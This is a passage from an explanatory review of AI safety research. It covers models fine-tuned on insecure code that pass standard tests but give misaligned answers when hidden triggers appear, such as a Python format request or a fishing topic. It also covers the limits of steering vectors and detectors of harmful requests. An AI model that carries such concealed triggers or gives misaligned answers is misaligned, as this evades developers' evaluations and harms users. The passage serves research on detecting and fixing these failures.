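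*Conditional misalignment*, a later study by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), makes these results look less complete. They too began with models trained on insecure code, then fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code. Wang's secure-code examples were closer to the original harmful data, which may make them a better remedy, but Wang and colleagues did not report checking for such hidden triggers.

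Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with harmless conversations in one training set. They then asked the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, normal | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
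| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only normal questions would have found almost nothing wrong. The topic of a question can also trigger misaligned answers. A GPT-4o model trained on a mix of ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

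These experiments tested harmless data and further training, which aren't feature interventions, so they don't show that CAFT or BLOCK-EM would fail in the same way. Nadaf did find a hint of the problem in the model with edited weights. Its measured preference for misaligned answers rose past the relapse threshold when the prompt contained a trigger, though the test used only one setting. The main BLOCK-EM results come from general questions, so they don't show whether financial wording would bring back misalignment learned from financial advice.

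Fixes that leave a trigger behind can still be worthwhile. Dubiński and colleagues found that their remedies often eliminated misalignment on ordinary prompts and also reduced it on prompts with a trigger. But the average rate on ordinary prompts is a poor measure of the misalignment that remains. A developer who knows what the harmful training data looked like can write test prompts that resemble it. Finding the triggers is much harder without that knowledge.

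### Steering on unfamiliar prompts

Steering vectors can also fail without any further training. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested them on the kind of prompts used to build them and on altered prompts. The vectors often carried over well, but for several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt made them ineffective. Even on familiar prompts, the effect varied between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended. A patch that helps on average can therefore make things worse for some users.

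Tan and colleagues found that spurious biases explained part of this variation for some concepts. A steering vector is an average difference between two sets of examples, so it can include differences other than the intended one, as the drain direction at Dunedin did.

Developers can check for one source of trouble in advance. Suppose that **d**ᵢ is the difference in activations for the i-th pair of examples and **v** is the average of these differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures their agreement as

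agreement = average of cos(**d**ᵢ, **v**).

If every pair differs in the same direction, the agreement is 1. If the differences are equal in length but half point 120 degrees away from the other half, the agreement is 0.5, and **v** lies between the two directions and describes none of the pairs well. The paper finds that steering works more reliably when agreement is higher and when the two sets of activations are more clearly separated. Both measures are calculated from the examples used to build the vector, so a high value doesn't guarantee that new users' prompts will behave like those examples.

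A steering vector could also keep the right direction and still fail because its strength no longer suits the prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses a judge to sort steered answers into those with too little effect, those that succeed and those pushed too far. The range of strengths that works differs substantially between concepts, prompts, steering methods and models. A strength tuned on the developer's prompts is therefore like a decision threshold tuned at one hospital, such as the one that failed for Chapagai's network at Stanford.

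Developers can't make safety patches hold up in new conditions just by steering harder, because steering can also harm a model's other abilities. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a patch that amplifies latents linked to declining unsafe requests. The patch made a small Microsoft model more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, including those spread over several messages. It also lowered the model's performance on general benchmarks, so it affected users with harmless requests too.

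*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can cause emergent misalignment, the problem that other patches try to prevent. Nadaf deliberately produced it by adding the persona directions to a model that had received no harmful training. At the highest steering strength that kept nearly all answers coherent, 45.4% of them were misaligned.

Tests in other languages are still rare in this research. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) varies the language of the prompt in its tests for side effects, which cover up to 500 concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. The concepts come from a general list of SAE latents, so success with them would be only indirect evidence about a patch for malice or refusal.

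### Detecting harmful requests

Developers could limit a patch's side effects by using a detector to switch it on only when needed, but the detector would also have to work on unfamiliar prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) seems a promising basis for the detector, because a latent with a clear meaning might generalize better than a probe fitted to one dataset.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on requests with harmful intent. They trained detectors on one set of prompts and tested them on a different kind of prompt. The SAE-based detectors did worse than ordinary linear probes, which took little compute and performed very well. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

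Other tests are less one-sided. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examines whether a model's features indicate that a question can be answered from the information provided. Ordinary probes beat single SAE latents on data like the training data, but results on four other datasets were mixed, and both methods varied widely. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. SAEs also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations in data, but the researchers then obtained similar results without them.

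These comparisons concern detection, and a latent that is a poor detector may still be a good target for a patch. Wang and colleagues used an SAE to find the toxic persona latent, which they expected would have taken longer with simpler methods, and they confirmed its effect by steering. An ordinary probe may be better for deciding when to apply such a patch, provided developers test it on requests unlike those used to train it.
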